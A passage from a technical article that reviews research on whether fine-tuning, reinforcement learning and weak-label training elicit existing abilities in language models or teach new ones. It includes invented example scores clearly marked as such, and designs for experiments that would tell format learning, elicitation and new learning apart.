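Another approach counts how many of a model's parameters have to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a model before and after full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. A hundred 32-bit parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, which leaves little room for new knowledge. But that is enough for a yes-or-no label for each of 1,000 mushroom species,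 so on a narrow task, a small parameter count can't prove that training elicited knowledge the model already had.

How much training an ability takes also depends on the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model, was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The same method gave the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions small or negative gains. This suggests that the largest model already had most of the ability and that 29 examples were too few to teach it to the others.

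### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

A similar dispute concerns whether reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers can teach a model something new. The reward indicates whether the model's answer was right but doesn't provide a better one, so training can only reinforce solutions the model sometimes finds by itself. Training could still build new abilities out of small steps, as it has in games such as Go.

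*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2% before training, and A in 90% and B in 0% after training. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

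In every model family and benchmark tested, trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

A model can reach the right answer by luck when it has so many attempts, so the team read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2026 paper discussed earlier, similarly found that the untrained model could already solve all 29 problems that training seemed to have taught it.

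Part of the improvement on single attempts may come from learning how to format answers. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base models no solved examples, and they note that these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers as a result. A few-shot prompt would probably have narrowed the gap on single attempts.

Ability is again a matter of degree here. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts barely has the ability, and even random text would contain a solution given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but respond that the base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. Their conclusion also covers only the reinforcement learning methods of the time, and they suggest that longer training or more interaction with an environment might extend the range of problems a model can solve.

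Distillation, which trains a student on a stronger model's worked solutions, produced models that solved problems their base models did not solve even with many attempts. Unlike a reward, a worked solution can contain a step that the student would never have generated. A weak supervisor's solutions can also contain such steps, but only where the supervisor has knowledge that the student lacks.

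## Experiments that tell the three explanations apart

Most of the studies so far report only two or three of the scores that would distinguish format learning, elicitation and new learning, and scores from other models or test sets can't replace the missing ones. A cleaner experiment would test one model on the same questions under a sequence of conditions.

### Eight conditions on one model

Suppose a base model has to judge whether answers to science questions are correct. The test has 1,000 questions, half of the answers are correct, and the weak supervisor is right 65% of the time. All the scores here are invented.

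| Condition | Score | What the condition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 50% | the starting point |
| Zero-shot prompt, calibrated | 57% | removes a bias towards one answer word |
| Few-shot prompt, 16 random labels | 63% | shows real questions and the form of the answer |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 random labels | 63% | changes the weights, with no information about which answers are correct |
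| Few-shot prompt, 16 weak labels | 68% | labels that beat chance |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 weak labels | 72% | many such labels, and changed weights |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 correct labels | 76% | the same amount of data without the mistakes |
| Fine-tuning on 30,000 correct labels | 86% | more data |

Calibration alone raised the score to 57%, so a misplaced cut-off explains only part of the failure. If it explained all of it, calibration would have raised the score to 72% without the weak labels.

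A model can't learn which answers are correct from random labels. If a random-label prompt had reached 72%, that would be strong evidence against new learning. If it had stayed at 57%, that would be evidence against the simplest kind of format learning, in which the model only needs to see what an answer looks like. Fine-tuning on random labels is the same test, but it changes the model's weights. Researchers should choose the stopping point in advance, since a score of 50% might mean only that the run was too long.

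If the supervisor's mistakes are random, the 16 weak labels in the few-shot prompt, which are right 65% of the time, contain about one bit of information in total. That can help the model choose between two readings of the task, but it is too little for it to learn much science. So if this prompt had matched fine-tuning on weak labels, new learning would again be an unlikely explanation.

Replacing the 2,000 weak labels with correct ones raises the score by four points, which is how much the supervisor's mistakes had lowered it. A much larger difference would be evidence against format learning. Using 30,000 correct labels instead of 2,000 adds the last ten points. This rise from 76% suggests that the larger set taught the model something, but it doesn't show that weak labels would teach the same things. Testing that would require a ninth condition with 30,000 weak labels.

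The choice of ceiling also changes the PGR. The student scores seven points above its supervisor, so its PGR is 7/11, or 0.64, if the small set of correct labels sets the ceiling, and 7/21, or 0.33, if the large set does.

With 1,000 test questions, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about two points if the mistakes are unrelated. The nine-point gap between random and weak labels is much too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the four-point gap between weak and correct labels is only just distinguishable from chance.

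### Splitting the gain

Fine-tuning on weak labels beats the zero-shot prompt by 22 points, which divide as follows:

$$72 - 50 = (63 - 50) + (72 - 63) = 13 + 9$$

Thirteen points, or 59% of the gain, need no correct labels. The other nine depend on labels that are better than chance.

The 13 points may include some elicitation as well as format, and the nine points may include, besides knowledge, a pure convention such as the meaning of two arbitrary label words.

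The nine-point difference also doesn't distinguish elicitation from teaching. One model might already represent which answers are correct but judge them by how well written they are, until fine-tuning on weak labels makes it judge them by their facts. Another might have no information about some of the subjects and learn the usual answer by averaging many noisy labels. Both could score 63% after fine-tuning on random labels and 72% after fine-tuning on weak ones.

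The type of training also doesn't show which explanation is right. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already reachable behaviour more likely from training that extends what the model can reach. On this view, fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can extend what the model can reach, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make reachable behaviour more likely.

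### The closest published comparisons

Shrivastava and colleagues ran most of the sequence on Llama 3.1 base models, but they didn't use a weak supervisor or fine-tune on random labels. In the condition closest to random-label fine-tuning, the model saw a few randomly labelled examples, labelled the training set itself, and then trained on its own labels. This recovered 62–96% of the gap between the model without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on correct labels. The model's own judgement made its labels better than random, so this result can't replace a test of fine-tuning on random labels.

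*Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov et al., 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B across 13 language tasks, using both correct labels and labels the model produced itself. In its fine-tuning method, the model labels a batch of questions and is trained to make each label more predictable from the others, as measured by a copy that is not fine-tuned. This alone could lead the model to give every question the same label, as ICM did without its consistency rule, so a second term in the training objective rewards it for spreading its answers over all the permitted labels.

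The table gives five of the tasks and the average over all 13, in per cent.

| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot, own labels | Few-shot, correct labels | Fine-tuned, own labels | Fine-tuned, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 65.5 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| SUBJ | 42.9 | 74.2 | 89.2 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| COPA | 81.0 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 85.7 |
| HellaSwag | 46.0 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 87.1 |
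| TREC | 42.7 | 59.0 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 93.7 |
| Average | 60.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 90.1 |

Fine-tuning on the model's own labels gained 23 points on average, compared with 30 for correct labels. Correct labels added nothing on Amazon reviews but almost 32 points on TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. Some of that gain may come from learning how TREC's creators drew its categories, and some from learning to sort better, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

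Having the model reason before answering lowered the zero-shot average to 57.0%, so a lack of intermediate reasoning was not the main problem on these tasks.

### Label quantity and label quality

If weak labels only point to something the model already knows, adding more beyond a modest number should help little. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, varied the number and accuracy of labels on yes/no tasks, most of them from the OpenAI experiments. The student was Llama-3 8B, and the weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B trained on 8,000 correct labels.

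They set the price of a correct label at $1 in an imaginary currency and the price of a weak label at $0.10. The student trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and for each budget they looked for the best mix. These are averages over three datasets:

| Budget | Share of labels that are weak in the best mix | Accuracy | Accuracy with two weak examples in each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
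| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

Most of these figures vary by one to three points between runs. Weak labels alone work best on a small budget, correct labels alone on a large one, and a mixture in between. On a budget of $257, a mixture with 90% weak labels has roughly 1,220 weak labels and 135 correct ones.

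Mallen and Belrose explain the switch by diminishing returns. Weak labels improve the model at first, but once it has learned most of what it can from them, spending money on correct labels helps more. Weak labels that repeat the same mistakes would produce this pattern. The training schedule may also have contributed. Each stage lasted at most 625 updates of 32 examples, or 20,000 examples in total, so a student with 40,000 weak labels would have been trained on only half of them.

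Adding two weakly labelled examples to every prompt raised accuracy at the $65 budget by five points, even though two such examples contain almost no information. Correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well, whereas the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered a great deal. Mallen and Belrose think the prompt examples make the task more salient.

They regard fine-tuning on these tasks as elicitation, because a few dozen or a few hundred examples often improved the model's answers to new questions on unrelated subjects. The argument is good for small budgets but weaker for the ten points between $257 and $4,097, where the best result took thousands of correct labels.

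Their table of methods has no zero-shot score. The fine-tuned students also started with a new, randomly initialized output layer, so some of the first labels must have gone into training that layer. A few-shot prompt with weak labels, which uses the original output layer, scored 58%.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On a yes/no version of MMLU, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they elicited most of it in the 70B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, but it was a finished chat model that had already received a lot of other training.

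This kind of curve is easy to misread if the training procedure changes along with the amount of data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out that the information a model absorbs depends on the learning rate and the stopping rule as well as on the data. One remedy, as with the chess puzzles, is to repeat the small set until the model has trained for as many updates as on the large one, though this risks overfitting.

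### Tests that separate elicitation from new learning

Researchers can score the student on just the cases its supervisor got wrong. In the invented example, the student might be right on 86% of the cases the supervisor got right and 46% of those it got wrong, or 72% overall. But the 46% doesn't show where the student's corrections came from, since averaging over the weak labels also corrects random mistakes.

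A more informative experiment is to reverse every training label on chemistry questions. Averaging would then teach the student the wrong chemistry answers. If the student still answers correctly, it must be relying on what it knew before or on something it learned from the other subjects. If it answers incorrectly, it may still know the right answers and have learned to treat chemistry as an exception, so this test can support elicitation but can't refute it.

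These experiments should also separate training questions from new ones, because on a training question a student may just be repeating the label it saw. Goel and colleagues found that students fell back on their initial judgements more often on unseen examples.

Another experiment is to leave one subject, such as chemistry, out of the labels and then test the model on it. If the model learned separate facts from the labels, it should not improve on chemistry. An improvement would rule out memorised facts as the explanation, but not a new general skill, such as checking whether an answer addresses the question.

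To test for format learning, researchers can fine-tune the model to answer "True" or "False", then have it pick the better of two answers to the same questions. If the gain came only from familiarity with the two words, the fine-tuned model should do no better than the original model on the new format. Both models should get the same few randomly labelled examples of that format, so that neither scores lower just because the format is unfamiliar. A gain that carries over counts against format learning but fits both elicitation and teaching. It is harder to interpret the result if the gain disappears, because fine-tuning can make a model keep producing its old answer words.

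The cleanest way to separate elicitation from teaching is to change what the student knew beforehand. Researchers could pretrain two small models on the same text, but with the chemistry removed for the second, and then fine-tune both on the same weak chemistry labels. If the labels elicit existing knowledge, only the first model should gain much more from them than from random labels, whereas if they teach, both should. The comparison fails if removing the chemistry also removes vocabulary the second model needs to understand the questions. Fictional facts avoid this problem, because any model can read an ordinary sentence containing an invented name it has never seen.

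These experiments require pretraining, so they are practical mainly for small models, which are the least like the models people care about. Using saved checkpoints from a large model's pretraining instead takes less compute, as in the Pythia experiments of Yao and colleagues, but early checkpoints are worse at every task, not just the one being studied.

### Limits of the split

The gain attributed to each step depends on the order in which the steps are added. In the invented example, calibration raises the zero-shot score from 50% to 57%, and a random-label prompt without calibration scores 63%. Suppose the two together score 64%. If calibration comes first, it adds seven points and the examples add another seven. If the examples come first, they add 13 points and calibration adds one. The order matters because both steps remove the same bias, so most of the second step's effect has already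 been achieved by the first. Averaging over the two orders gives calibration four points, but that figure depends on the choice to average and isn't a property of the model. Researchers should report the score for each combination as well as the gain from each step.

Subtracting a few-shot score from a fine-tuned one mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the method. With correct labels in both cases, Gadetsky and colleagues measured 59.1% for prompting and 87.1% for fine-tuning on HellaSwag, but 92.3% and 85.7% on COPA. Weak and random labels should therefore be compared within one method. In the invented example, scores are five points higher with weak labels than with random ones in prompting, and nine points higher in fine-tuning.

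Correct labels can also leak into the experiment through the choice of settings. Suppose someone tries ten equally good prompts and keeps the one with the highest score on 1,000 test questions. If the ten scores vary independently, the winner will look about two percentage points better than it is. A fresh test set removes this bias, but if correct labels guided the choice, the "zero-shot" prompt still had supervision. Using correct labels to choose when to stop fine-tuning causes the same problems.

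Mallen and Belrose handle this better than most. They used a validation set with labels of the same quality as the training labels to decide when to stop training, and they counted those labels towards the budget. They tuned the learning rates with correct labels, but on two datasets that are not in the table above. Canavan and colleagues used more supervision. They chose the layer that worked best for one of their unsupervised methods on the unmodified mathematics data, and they used correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised scale meant "true". If anything, these choices favour the unsupervised methods.

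### When training brings out the wrong concept

If two concepts usually agree on the test questions, the test set can't show which one the model has learned, and all the conditions so far assume that it can. Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which truth competes with another concept, and in February 2026 reported how existing methods perform on them without correct labels for the task.

The researchers compared zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts with random labels, and bootstrapped prompts, in which the model's predictions from one round become the labelled examples in the next. They also tested linear probes. One, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations along which the "yes" and "no" versions of a claim get confident, opposite scores. Another uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main direction in which the two versions differ. A third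 is trained on correct labels for an easier task, comparing the sizes of two numbers, in the hope that it will carry over. They added two ideas of their own, combining many probes and mixing the easy labels with the unsupervised training.

The first task was the one described earlier, choosing between two mathematics solutions. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points when the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. Extra punctuation on a random solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than five points, and a change of tense changed it by less than two.

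Natural distractions did more damage. On LIAR, the set of political statements, only the combined PCA probes avoided sorting by political leaning when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but all the methods except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as well as they tracked explicitness, or better. The prompts already stated the question plainly, so clearer wording alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

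A second group of datasets had unbalanced classes. In Ctrl-Z, each case is a sequence of ten computer commands, and the malicious sequences download and run dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers wasn't trained on those sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

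Scores were already low on the balanced version. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to distracting features such as length. Style may be another such feature. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could partly separate the two by style.

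Imbalance did not always hurt. On mathematics solutions, the CCS and PCA probes did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but significantly worse when every solution was right. The result with all-wrong solutions surprised the researchers, because their normalisation step should have removed the information about truth.

The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the solutions scores near the extremes and the opinions scores in the middle. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics:

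$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

G is the set of scores for mathematics, P is the set for politics, and μ is the mean of each. The measure is 0.5 if the two sets look alike, and 0.9 if they have the same mean but the mathematics scores have nine times the variance. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but every method that worked without correct labels for the task stayed below 0.6 on this measure. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The CCS probe separated mathematics from politics instead of true from false.

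None of the new combinations fixed these problems reliably. The tests didn't include fine-tuning the language model or weak-to-strong training, so they don't show how much worse a student trained on weak labels would do. Weak labels could help rule out some of the distractions, but they could also make things worse, since a hurried annotator may be swayed by the same professor.

A method can therefore do well on standard benchmarks because truth happens to be the most noticeable concept there, and then bring out a different concept on a harder task. Without correct labels for that task, nobody would see the failure. For example, a reward model that always prefers the longer reply scores 70% on a test where the longer reply is better in 70% of pairs, but 0% on the remaining pairs. Reporting those pairs separately takes no extra work when the labels exist, and in the invented sequence above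 it would show whether the 72% came from judging the science or from something that usually goes with it.
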